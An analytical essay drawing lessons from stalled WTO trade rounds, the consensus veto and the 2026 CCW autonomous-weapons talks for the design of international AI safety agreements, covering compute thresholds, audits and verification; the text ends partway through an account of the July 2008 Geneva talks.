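# Lessons from Stalled Trade Talks for International AI Safety Agreements

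## Trade rounds, AI safety talks and three ways to build an agreement

An AI safety agreement is an international commitment by states to limit severe risks from advanced AI. Governments that want one must choose between a single deal with every country, a deal among willing countries, and a series of smaller deals on single subjects. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have tried all three approaches since 2001, and their negotiations have been stalled for much of that time. When members resumed talks in autumn 2026 after a long break, Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, asked aloud whether they were optimistic and answered "If I'm honest, not really", according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

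### The WTO and its rounds

The WTO is the organisation in Geneva where governments write the rules of world trade and argue over whether others are following them. It opened on 1 January 1995 and has 166 members, which account for more than 98% of world trade. Over three-quarters of them are developing economies or economies in transition to the market, according to the WTO's *What we stand for*. Joining is slow, and Timor-Leste, the 166th member, negotiated its terms for seven and a half years before it joined in August 2024, according to the UN's *Accession* page. No member has ever left, as DJ Nordquist, a deputy director-general, noted in a speech included in World Trade Scanner's *WTO Launched Study on Future of World Trade* (2026).

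The WTO's top decision-making body is the Ministerial Conference, a meeting of trade ministers usually held every two years. The fourteenth was in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Between conferences, ambassadors in Geneva run the WTO through the General Council. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision by formally objecting.

A trade round is a long negotiation on many subjects at once, and rounds are older than the WTO. As the WTO recounts in *The GATT years*, fifteen countries began bargaining over tariffs (taxes on imports) in December 1945. By October 1947 a group of 23 had exchanged 45,000 tariff concessions, affecting about a fifth of world trade, and signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. Seven more rounds followed, and they grew. The Tokyo Round included 102 countries and lasted from 1973 to 1979. The Uruguay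 Round ran for seven and a half years and ended by creating the WTO. Its negotiators treated all subjects as a single undertaking, in which nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, and members kept that principle when they launched the Doha Round in 2001. The WTO's *Modalities, formulas and modes* describes what followed as more than a decade of "desultory negotiations".

The reason for bundling is political. A government may want to cut its farm tariffs but fear a backlash from its farmers. If the talks cover only farming, its ministers go home with a loss to explain. In a package, they can point to new export markets for the country's manufacturers. Negotiators call it issue linkage when they join subjects so that a gain on one offsets a loss on another. The WTO gives as an example the Uruguay Round's agreement to reform farm trade, on which the Tokyo Round had made little progress.

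Under the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, a member that gives a trade advantage to one partner must give it to all the others. If Japan cuts its tariff on Indonesian bicycles from 15% to 5%, it must also charge 5% on Brazilian and Norwegian bicycles. *Why the most-favoured nation principle matters for business* (2025), a guide from the International Chamber of Commerce, presents the rule as a guarantee of equal treatment. Exceptions allow countries in a free trade agreement to give one another better terms, and rich countries to do the same for poorer ones. The WTO argues that the rule helps countries with little economic leverage, because they get the best terms available without having to bargain for them. According to WTO figures on the eTrade for all site, the share of world goods trade on MFN terms fell from 80% in 2024 to around 72% by early 2026, after a burst of new tariffs and greater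 use of preferential deals.

MFN also allows free riding. If twenty members cut their tariffs on an MFN basis, the other 146 get the lower tariffs without giving anything in return. A small group therefore has good reason to wait until its members account for most of the trade in question, a share that negotiators call critical mass.

### What states might promise about AI

Advanced AI has no equivalent of the WTO rulebook. Governments have issued many principles and voluntary commitments since 2019, and researchers who think these are too weak have proposed treaties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and is a fair guide to what a state might sign.

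Most proposals first define which models they cover, usually by training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It is also easier to monitor than, say, the quality of the training data, because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain.

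Proposed compute thresholds for regulating AI differ by a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, which is also the threshold in the EU's AI Act for models with "systemic risk". Any threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet at least once a year to revise it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have suggested revisions as often as every couple of months, which is much faster than WTO members update their rules.

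The duties for a model over the line range from mild to drastic, and the mildest is testing. A state would make its developers check a new model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or acquiring weapons, before they release it or develop it further. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI already run some such tests on their own models, but the results are hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, observes that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless, because a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. So the drafters would have to decide who carries the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers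 to show that it is safe.

A state could also promise to report serious incidents to the others, as governments already do for nuclear accidents that affect other countries. This would take fairly little effort, though a government may be reluctant to tell its rivals what went wrong in its companies' laboratories.

Agreements based on inspection would require more. Scholefield and colleagues propose mandatory audits of a developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. Some proposals go as far as a ban. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty reserves models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibits any above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

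### Who builds frontier AI and where governments discuss it

Very few states would have much to do under such a treaty. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, and in late 2026 the strongest publicly released ones come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other American developers, including Meta and xAI, are behind them. China is the only other country whose companies come close, and their best models trail by some months.

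Frontier AI development is much more concentrated than trade. Every country trades, and membership of the trading system has grown from GATT's 23 founders to the WTO's 166. Washington and Beijing have authority over nearly all frontier development, so an agreement between them, if they could reach one, would achieve critical mass at once. Other states develop little frontier AI but are still exposed to its risks, and a few supply hardware that the two leaders need. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them. Scholefield and colleagues report three main arguments for international rules: the hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance will probably need the help of several countries; AI harms cross borders; and competition tempts states to neglect safety.

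Governments already discuss AI in many places. A series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and continued in South Korea and France, and a separate series covers military uses. The UN General Assembly has decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, which have fewer members, have their own texts and processes. Engineers and officials write technical standards in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and the AI safety institutes have had an international network since 2024. Some governments also talk in pairs, as the United States and China have done. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists this proposal among China's contributions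 and argues for a single system centred on the UN.

Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant of these efforts. Companies and campaigners often attend, but in Natorski's account states still set the agenda, negotiate and control what happens afterwards. This makes the talks more like trade diplomacy than the mix of participants suggests.

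### The three designs

The three ways of building an agreement differ in who joins and what the deal covers, and they can overlap. A plurilateral agreement binds only the members that join it and often deals with a single issue. A club reserves certain benefits for members that meet its conditions.

| Design | Who joins | What it covers | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive deal by consensus | Every member of the organisation | Many subjects in one package | There are none, but any member can block the deal |
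| Plurilateral agreement or club | The willing | Usually one subject or a few related ones | They owe nothing; they may share the benefits or find themselves shut out |
| Issue-by-issue agreement | All members or some of them | One subject, without waiting for others | None if everyone joins; otherwise the same as for a plurilateral agreement |

The first two designs were tried at the same time, at the start of the modern trading system. While the 23 were negotiating tariffs, more than 50 countries were drafting a charter for an International Trade Organization, with rules on employment, commodity agreements, restrictive business practices, investment and services as well as trade. They agreed the charter in Havana in March 1948, but several national legislatures would not ratify it. The most serious opposition was in the US Congress, although the US government had been one of the charter's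 main promoters, and in 1950 the government gave up on it. GATT, which its founders had brought into force "provisionally" to protect their tariff cuts in the meantime, lasted for 47 years.

This partly supports starting small, but the small deal had an advantage that an AI club may lack. Its members were cutting tariffs, which most of them wanted to do anyway, and they expected the larger organisation to arrive soon. Negotiators agreed on the charter, but it failed in national parliaments, where a plurilateral agreement can fail just as easily.

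The debate over these designs continues. Isaac Ouro-Nimini Hansen, an adviser at the Swedish government agency Kommerskollegium, argues in the agency's *Plurilateral Agreements and the future of WTO Trade Negotiations* that consensus has become harder to reach among 166 members with such different interests, and that the WTO should accept plurilateral agreements as a legitimate complement to agreements among all members. To address the common worry that poorer countries will be left behind, Hansen proposes making the talks more transparent, setting out a clear path for joining later, and offering technical help to governments that lack the staff to judge whether they should join.

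### What the comparison can prove

Trade is an informative case because much else stays the same when the design of an agreement changes. The governments involved are largely the ones that would negotiate over AI, including the United States and China, and they have worked under one institution with a long public record. In trade, as in AI, every government would like the others to restrain themselves while it keeps its own freedom of action, and each faces domestic industries that will lobby against a deal.

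A record like this can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how likely it is. If one WTO member can block what the others want, an AI treaty body with the same voting rule will run the same risk. The WTO once reviewed its own history to see whether single-sector talks do better than big packages, and judged the evidence inconclusive. The Uruguay package succeeded after looking hopeless, talks on maritime transport alone then failed after two years, and in 1997 members concluded separate deals on telecommunications, information technology equipment and financial services. There are few cases, and negotiators choose the format that seems to suit the problem, so a success may owe more to an easy subject than to the format.

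Failure also does less damage in trade. When a round collapses, the old rules stay in force and most goods still cross borders on MFN terms. According to Nordquist's speech in World Trade Scanner, members eventually report about half of the trade concerns they raise in WTO committees as resolved. If AI talks collapse, governments fall back on national laws and voluntary promises. Cheating is also easier to spot in trade. An exporter who pays 15% where a government promised 5% will find out at the customs post and complain. If a company secretly trains a model above an agreed threshold, nobody is in the exporter's position to notice, so an AI agreement would need verification, meaning checks by other parties, which tariff negotiators could mostly do without.

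## How the consensus rule gives every member a veto

The WTO Agreement contains a full set of voting rules, but members almost never use them. They decide by consensus instead, as they did under GATT. Article IX commits them to continuing this practice. Under a footnote to the article, they have reached consensus if no member present at the meeting when the decision is taken "formally objects".

The WTO adopts a decision by consensus if no member at the meeting objects, so nobody has to say yes. Typically, the chair of a WTO body spends weeks consulting delegations, mostly in private, until none of them seems ready to object. At the formal meeting, the chair reads out the proposed decision and asks whether members can agree to it. If no one objects, the chair brings down the gavel and the decision stands for the whole membership, including members that dislike it and members that did not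 attend. Some of the smallest members have no office in Geneva to send delegates from.

A delegation with doubts can put them on record and still let a text through. At the Yaoundé conference in March 2026, Indonesia was worried about how the WTO's 2022 agreement on fishing subsidies fits with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Members got past this by circulating Indonesia's statement as an official conference document, according to *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, a review by the think tank IISD. To stop a decision, a delegation has to object openly. It doesn't legally need reasons or allies, but a small country that depends on exports to a larger one may later suffer for objecting.

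If consensus fails, Article IX allows a vote, with one vote per member whatever its size. The majority depends on the type of decision.

| Decision | What the treaty requires | Members needed, out of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | Majority of votes cast | Depends on turnout |
| Official interpretation of an agreement | Three quarters of members | 125 |
| Waiver of a member's obligation | Three quarters of members | 125 |
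| Admission of a new member | Two thirds of members | 111 |
| Most amendments | Two thirds of members; many amendments bind only those that accept them | 111 |
| Amendment of the MFN rule or of Article IX itself | Acceptance by every member | 166 |
| Addition of a plurilateral agreement to Annex 4 | Consensus only | No objection |

In 1995, the WTO's first year, members voted on Ecuador's accession and on some waivers. That November they agreed to seek consensus on accessions and waivers too, and they have hardly voted since.

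The WTO's founders reversed the rule only for trade disputes. Under GATT, the country that lost a case could block the ruling. Since 1995, a ruling has stood unless every member, including the winner, objects to it. Lawyers call this reverse consensus. But appointing appeals judges still takes ordinary consensus. The United States withheld its consent, and the Appellate Body stopped functioning around 2020. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) treats this as one of the origins of the current talks on WTO reform.

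### The arithmetic of 166 vetoes

If each of the 166 members independently has a 99% chance of accepting a given text, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99¹⁶⁶, or about 19%. Under the same assumptions, the chance would be about 95% for five members and about 79% for 23, the number of GATT's founders.

The chance of consensus is very sensitive to the assumed probability that each member accepts. If that probability is 95%, the chance of consensus drops to about one in 5,000. For an even chance of consensus, each member has to be 99.6% likely to accept. If each member is only 75% likely to accept a text, it would win a two-thirds majority about 99% of the time but would practically never get a consensus.

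Limiting talks to a few governments does not guarantee agreement. Two governments that decide independently, each with a 43% chance of accepting, will both accept just under a fifth of the time, about the same as 166 governments at 99% each. If Washington and Beijing are each more likely than not to refuse an AI safety agreement, it will probably fail even if no other country has a veto.

In practice, members do not decide independently. The EU and its 27 member states are all WTO members and take one position, so 28 of the 166 memberships act as one. That alone raises the 19% to about 25%. African countries, the least developed countries and other groups also coordinate. Governments watch one another too, and a small delegation that finds a text barely acceptable will seldom want to be the last one objecting.

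Most important, governments can be persuaded not to use their veto in return for concessions, usually a longer transition period, an exemption, technical aid or a concession on another subject. In the fisheries talks, India has asked for a 25-year transition for developing countries. In Yaoundé, Indonesia wanted a document number in return for its agreement.

Paying objectors makes consensus much easier to reach than the multiplication suggests, but it also gives members a reason to object when they don't mind the text. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 to everyone else combined and costs one member 5. Any payment between 5 and 100 leaves both sides better off, so that member has reason to hold out for 90. If two members each hold out for 60, their demands exceed 100 and the agreement fails, although both would have accepted 10. No payment will persuade a government that simply prefers having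 no rule.

### Why governments keep it

Consensus protects small states from large ones, as diplomats who defend it usually point out. Under majority voting, a big economy could use aid and market access to win the votes it needed and ignore everybody else. Consensus also protects large states, which probably value that protection more. The 84 smallest members would form a majority while accounting for very little of world trade, and no American or Chinese government would let them rewrite its tariff schedule.

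That points to a stronger argument, about compliance. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli model sovereign countries that repeatedly decide whether to take a joint action, with no outside authority to enforce their decisions. Under majority rule, a country that loses a vote will comply only if the benefits of continued cooperation, including the votes it expects to win later, outweigh what it would lose by complying now. Majority rule can hold if countries care enough about the future. If they don't, the losers defect, and unanimity is the best rule the organisation can sustain, because every country that has to act has already agreed to do so.

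The argument fits AI rather well. If 120 states voted to halt training above some compute threshold and the United States voted against it, the vote would change very little. But the model supports a veto only for the countries whose compliance the agreement needs. For frontier AI, those are the United States and China, and perhaps the few countries that control the chip supply chain. The model doesn't justify letting a state with no frontier developers and no chip factories block the others.

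The legal scholar Richard Steinberg doubts that members' vetoes are equal in practice. In *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), he argues that the major trading powers, chiefly the United States and the European Community, shaped GATT and WTO texts long before other members could object. They drafted proposals between themselves, then brought in a few more countries at a time before putting a nearly finished text to the full membership. Weaker countries could object in theory, but the alternative to accepting was worse. At the end of the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT and joined the new WTO, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two biggest markets. On this view, powerful members accept the consensus rule because it makes the result they prefer look like everyone's choice.

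Developing countries evidently still worry about this. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that before Yaoundé, India, South Africa and Oman objected to how the WTO's reform talks were being run. They wanted the whole membership to have a say in choosing the facilitator, and warned that small-group consultations could sideline them. But Steinberg was describing a time when agreement between Washington and Brussels settled most things, which it no longer does. Brazil, China and India have enough weight to refuse a deal and hold out, and in both of the 2026 cases below, power helped countries block a text much more than it helped them get one adopted.

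The best-known criticism from inside the system is *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) by Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, a former member of the Appellate Body, and Lothar Ehring, an EU trade official. They accept that consensus gives decisions legitimacy, but object that members treat it as the only way to decide, although the treaty expressly provides for a vote if consensus fails. They also think it dangerous that rulings in disputes took effect almost automatically while the members' political bodies could not agree to correct or update the rules that the judges were applying. They would keep voting available as a last resort, partly because a member that holds out has more reason to bargain if it might be outvoted.

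Defenders of consensus reply that the threat would be empty because a large member would ignore a vote it lost, or leave, which is the problem Maggi and Morelli describe. Votes weighted by trade, similar to the International Monetary Fund's weighted votes, might satisfy the large members, but the small ones would have to agree to them first. In 2004, a panel led by Peter Sutherland, the WTO's first director-general, suggested as a compromise that a member blocking a widely supported measure should have to declare in writing that a vital national interest is at stake. This sensible rule would embarrass casual objectors, but it would do little to stop the governments that do the damage, which are happy to object in public.

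### Yaoundé, March 2026

In 1998 WTO members agreed to a temporary moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Nobody has settled exactly what it covers, but it probably includes downloaded books and software and may include the content of streaming services. Members renewed it at successive ministerial conferences for more than 25 years, but failed to renew it in Yaoundé.

The United States wanted to make the ban on taxing digital imports permanent. Brazil would accept a renewal of no more than about two years. India, which had earlier opposed any extension, eventually signalled that it could compromise. Several developing countries resisted a permanent ban because they wanted to keep the option of these taxes, both for revenue and to become less dependent on foreign technology companies. A facilitator, the official who brokers a text between the sides, drafted a decision with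 options of four to six years. Neither side moved far enough, and the conference ran out of time.

Washington refused Brazil's offer of a limited extension, and Brazil refused Washington's offer of a longer one. Under consensus, each could block the other's proposal, so there is no neutral way to say which government prevented a deal. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, blames Washington.

Oddly, the result was probably not what either side wanted. If Brazil could accept a two-year extension of the ban and the United States wanted a permanent one, both should have preferred two years to no extension, which is what they got. But a short extension would have weakened the American case for a permanent one next time, and each government may have expected the other to give way at the last minute.

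Other decisions fell with it because members had tied them together:

- A second moratorium, on "non-violation" complaints about intellectual property, lapsed too. These are cases in which a country complains that a policy has deprived it of expected benefits even though the policy breaks no rule. Washington wanted to allow them. Some developing countries insisted that if they had to accept a long e-commerce moratorium, they should get an equally long one here.
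- Ministers had more or less agreed on a plan for talks on WTO reform, but its formal adoption depended on a deal on e-commerce.
- The least developed countries lost a decision, long in the making, that would have extended their special treatment for a time after they graduate from that category.

Brazil had also insisted on linking e-commerce to progress on agriculture, where it disagreed with the United States. This linkage extended that disagreement to several subjects on which members were much closer.

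Ministers did agree to keep negotiating about fishing subsidies, and they approved modest texts on small economies and on how poorer countries apply food safety rules and product standards. Several of these decisions had been finished in Geneva beforehand, and few governments had much to lose from them. According to IISD, decisions became harder to reach as the political stakes rose.

Commentators disagree about when the e-commerce moratorium ended. Borlini (2026), in *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future*, says it ended when the conference opened, while IISD says it ended at the end of March. They probably differ because the 2024 extension was to last until the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first. Ministers sent the whole unfinished package back to the General Council. IISD noted that the Council had very rarely, if ever, had to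 settle matters of substance that ministers could not.

The veto was so destructive because the moratorium had an expiry date. A veto on new tariff cuts leaves the old tariffs in place, but the moratorium needed a fresh consensus each time it ran out, so a veto ended it. Anyone drafting an AI safety agreement will face the same choice between rules that expire and rules that stay in force until replaced. Compute thresholds, for example, need frequent revision. A single state could keep an obsolete threshold in place if it remains in force until all parties agree on a new one, or remove the threshold altogether if it expires without consensus. A third option is to let a technical body adjust the threshold unless a large majority of parties overrules it, roughly as the WTO did for dispute rulings.

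It also matters who is present when members take decisions. In September 2026 Cameroon, the host, circulated a paper noting that most ministers go home after about two days, before members take decisions. This had happened at the last four conferences. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) reprints the key passages and remarks that none of it is new. The officials who stay can still object on their governments' behalf, but they presumably have less freedom than a minister to drop an objection in return for something else.

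### Autonomous weapons, November 2026

The closest thing to an AI treaty negotiation under a consensus rule has been taking place elsewhere in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties, to which states add protocols on particular weapons. For more than ten years, its parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The subject is narrower than frontier AI, but the same large powers are involved, and the CCW shares the WTO's practice of letting one objection block a decision.

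From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had the task of drafting, by consensus, elements of an "instrument", a word chosen because it might or might not mean a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the report includes a description of the weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and points on accountability. The UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's assessment that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, important paragraphs had been lost, and the result was well below its expectations.

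Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject and said that moving the discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive. These positions are consistent, because a state that opposes new rules has every reason to praise a forum where it can veto them.

The Review Conference, held every few years to decide the treaty's direction, met from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on a legally binding protocol. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, put support at some 100 states. Jurist, a legal news service, cites a count of 98 by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, but that count includes states that are only "open to" negotiating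 a binding instrument. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about 77% of its members, 12 states more than a two-thirds majority would have required had there been a vote.

The conference got into trouble on the first day. Russia objected to the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, and kept the observers out, including the EU. Delegates went on informally to get around the veto. What happened to the proposal after that is known in unusual detail from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the adjectives need some discounting, but the sequence of drafts is specific:

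| When | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with weaker alternatives in brackets, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | A plain protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumed to become a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
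| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Almost every step went in one direction. The states that wanted a treaty were afraid of going home with nothing, and the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said publicly that they could not leave with empty hands. Russia could leave with nothing, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions that would allow negotiations of any kind. This put Russia in an excellent bargaining position, because under the consensus rule nothing could be agreed without it.

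Accounts differ on who was responsible. Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. A Swiss report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) singles out the United States "among others". Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) complained mostly about Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) gives the longest list. It relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules along with the United States.

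These accounts are consistent if disliking a treaty is distinguished from stopping the talks. Several governments disliked the treaty. The United States openly worked for a weaker result by proposing five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Russia obstructed the procedure from the first morning and, on Løvold's account, was still refusing to accept the word "negotiate" in the last hours. We don't know whether any other state would have formally objected if Russia had given way, because under the consensus rule one state's objection is enough. The others don't need to object, and no recorded vote shows where they stood. Planners of an AI agreement should therefore be careful about concluding that a single hold-out is the only obstacle.

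The decision gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. In 2028 it will report back and recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or something voluntary. Adopting a protocol would again require consensus.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward and said that the rules made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both are right, but the Red Cross has the stronger point on substance. The experts' previous mandate was already to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, and the new mandate leaves that nature just as open.

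Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. This has partly worked before. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, a group of willing states negotiated the Ottawa treaty of 1997 on their own. Most countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

### Reforming the rule by consensus

WTO members have been discussing their own decision-making for years. A retreat on the subject in July 2024 produced a report but no sign of convergence, according to Trade β Blog's timeline. Petter Ølberg, then the facilitator of the reform talks, reported no convergence in July, November and December 2025, and in December he also criticised delegations for failing to offer convincing ideas. Members broadly agree that they should keep consensus, but they disagree about most of what that means, including whether it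 could work differently for different kinds of decision.

In June 2026, after Yaoundé, the General Council reorganised the work into four tracks, each with an ambassador as facilitator. Katsuro Nagai of Japan facilitates the track on decision-making. According to the organisation's own report, WTO (2026), its participants met in October to discuss proposals from China, India and the United Kingdom on flexibility for members of differing capacity and on the role of plurilateral agreements. Both are ways around a blocked consensus. But adding a plurilateral agreement to the rulebook also requires consensus, and in Yaoundé India alone still opposed one on investment that 129 members support.

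The WTO's report describes a clear shift toward more substantive discussion. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) is much gloomier. It quotes an expert who found the facilitators' October papers "soul destroying reading", and suggests that the claims of progress rest mainly on how much delegations have said and written. Members still disagreed about how to organise the talks, with some wanting to replace the broad tracks with narrower themes and others wanting to take stock of where they agreed. There was support for more talks in small groups, provided that these were transparent and representative, a condition that reflects the concern Steinberg had raised earlier.

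The calendar included further meetings in November, a session for ambassadors on 9 December and a General Council meeting later that month. The target is an outcome of some kind at the next ministerial conference, in 2028. Article IX already allows voting, so members could start voting at any time without amending the treaty. Changing the rule in Article IX would require all 166 members to accept the amendment.

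## Why the Doha Round stalled

The consensus rule, which gives every member a veto, cannot by itself explain why the Doha Round stalled. GATT members also decided by consensus, and they completed the Uruguay Round. The Doha Round began in 2001 with the same rule and the same kind of package, but after twenty-five years it has neither succeeded nor formally ended.

### From Doha to Nairobi

Trade ministers first tried to launch a new round in Seattle in 1999. They failed, partly because African and Caribbean ministers who had been shut out of the main negotiating room refused to join a consensus. They agreed to launch one in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001, two months after the 11 September attacks. In the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration* (2001), they gave the global economic slowdown as a reason to keep opening markets.

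The agenda had 21 subjects. The most important were farm tariffs, farm subsidies, tariffs on manufactured goods and trade in services. Ministers called it the Doha Development Agenda, because many poorer members felt they had done badly out of the Uruguay Round and wanted this one to make up for it. Members were to conclude nearly all of it as a single undertaking by 1 January 2005.

Members planned to agree first on "modalities", the formulas for cutting tariffs and subsidies, and then have each government apply the formulas to its own list of products. They missed the 31 March 2003 deadline for the farm formulas and have never finished the first stage.

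In September 2003 ministers met in Cancún, Mexico. The EU and the United States wanted a farm deal close to their own joint draft, and the EU also wanted talks on new subjects such as investment and competition policy. A bloc of emerging and developing countries refused, and the conference collapsed. Members revived the round in 2004 by agreeing on a framework and dropping most of the new subjects, but it was too late to meet the 2005 deadline. At the next conference, in Hong Kong in December 2005, they aimed to finish by the end of 2006. Talks broke down that year, again in Potsdam in 2007, and again in Geneva in July 2008.

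Leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, promised in November 2010 to finish the round by the end of 2011. According to Asia Pathways, finishing on time depended on five members: the United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil. In April 2011 the five gave up, saying they were too far apart.

By the Nairobi conference of December 2015, members could not agree on whether the round was still going on. The draft declaration, quoted by the Deccan Herald, recorded that many members reaffirmed the Doha mandates, while others did not, "as they believe new approaches are necessary". Rich members broadly wanted to move on, and developing countries wanted to keep a mandate that contained promises to them. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, concluded that the round's mandates continue because neither the General Council nor a ministerial conference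 has decided to end it (South Centre, 2016). Ending the round would also require consensus.

### How a package deal works

In the Uruguay Round, the single undertaking let governments bargain across subjects, so many developing countries accepted rules on patents and services that they disliked in return for better market access for their textiles and farm goods. It also prevented governments from signing only the parts they liked. *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization* (Hoekman, Winters and Ayele, 2021) calls the result a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which every active GATT member accepted.

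To see how issue linkage works, suppose countries X and Y are negotiating on two issues, and a third country, Z, cares about neither issue on its own.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Issue 2 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Both issues together | +2 | +2 | −1 |

Y would block a deal on issue 1 alone and X would block a deal on issue 2 alone, but both accept a package of the two because it leaves each 2 points better off. This works only because each gains more on one issue than it loses on the other. If X lost 5 points on issue 2 instead of 2, the package would leave X a point worse off, and Y would have to offer X something more.

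Z loses a point once both issues pass. A real country in this position might already export to X duty-free under a scheme for poor countries, and would lose its advantage when X cut its tariffs for every country. The World Bank expected something like this in 2005, when it warned that Bangladesh and many African countries would probably lose from the Doha Round.

The package is still worth having, because the three countries together gain 3 points. X and Y could cover Z's loss by paying it 1 point. But Z has a veto, and X and Y would rather give up 3.9 of their 4 points than get nothing, so Z can hold out for almost all 4. Splitting the net gain evenly would mean paying Z 2 points, which leaves each country 1 point ahead, but no rule makes Z accept that split.

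Governments seldom compensate each other in cash, so they would probably have to offer concessions on other issues instead. A concession to one country may hurt a third whose consent is also needed. Packages of concessions therefore tend to grow. A member may also withhold agreement on a proposal it has no objection to, because agreeing early would give up leverage.

Whether a country accepts a package depends heavily on what happens if it refuses. If refusing would leave it 5 points worse off, it will accept a package that leaves it 1 point worse off, without being paid to. A threat of this kind held the Uruguay Round package together, because countries that refused it would have lost guaranteed access to the two biggest markets. The Doha Round package was just as large, but countries that refused it lost nothing directly, since the 1994 agreements stayed in force either way.

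The Uruguay deal also made the next one harder to reach. According to Hoekman and colleagues, some developing countries had disliked parts of it from the start, others understood only later what they had agreed to, and rich countries kept their commitments unevenly. Because the WTO could now enforce the rules, poorer members could no longer ignore the parts that didn't suit them, as they often had under GATT. They entered the Doha Round with less trust in package deals.

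### Nine days in July 2008

The round probably came closest to success at a meeting of 30 to 40 ministers in Geneva from 21 to 29 July 2008. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, invited them to settle the formulas for farm and industrial tariffs so that members could finish the round by the end of the year. He was in a hurry because of the American presidential election in November, according to South Centre's day-by-day account, *The WTO's July 2008 Mini-Ministerial* (2008).

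Seven members did most of the bargaining: the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia, Brazil, India and China. India asked Lamy to include Indonesia, which coordinated a group of developing countries with vulnerable farmers, but he did not. No African country was in the room, and Switzerland complained bitterly in front of the whole membership. The other ministers waited in their hotels, and one left early, telling reporters "I have a government to run back home" (Khor 2008, *Trade*).

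On Friday 25 July, Lamy gave the seven one page of numbers. Brazil reportedly disliked them but could accept them. Kamal Nath, India's trade minister, said afterwards that he had never agreed. His main objection was to the special safeguard mechanism for farm imports.

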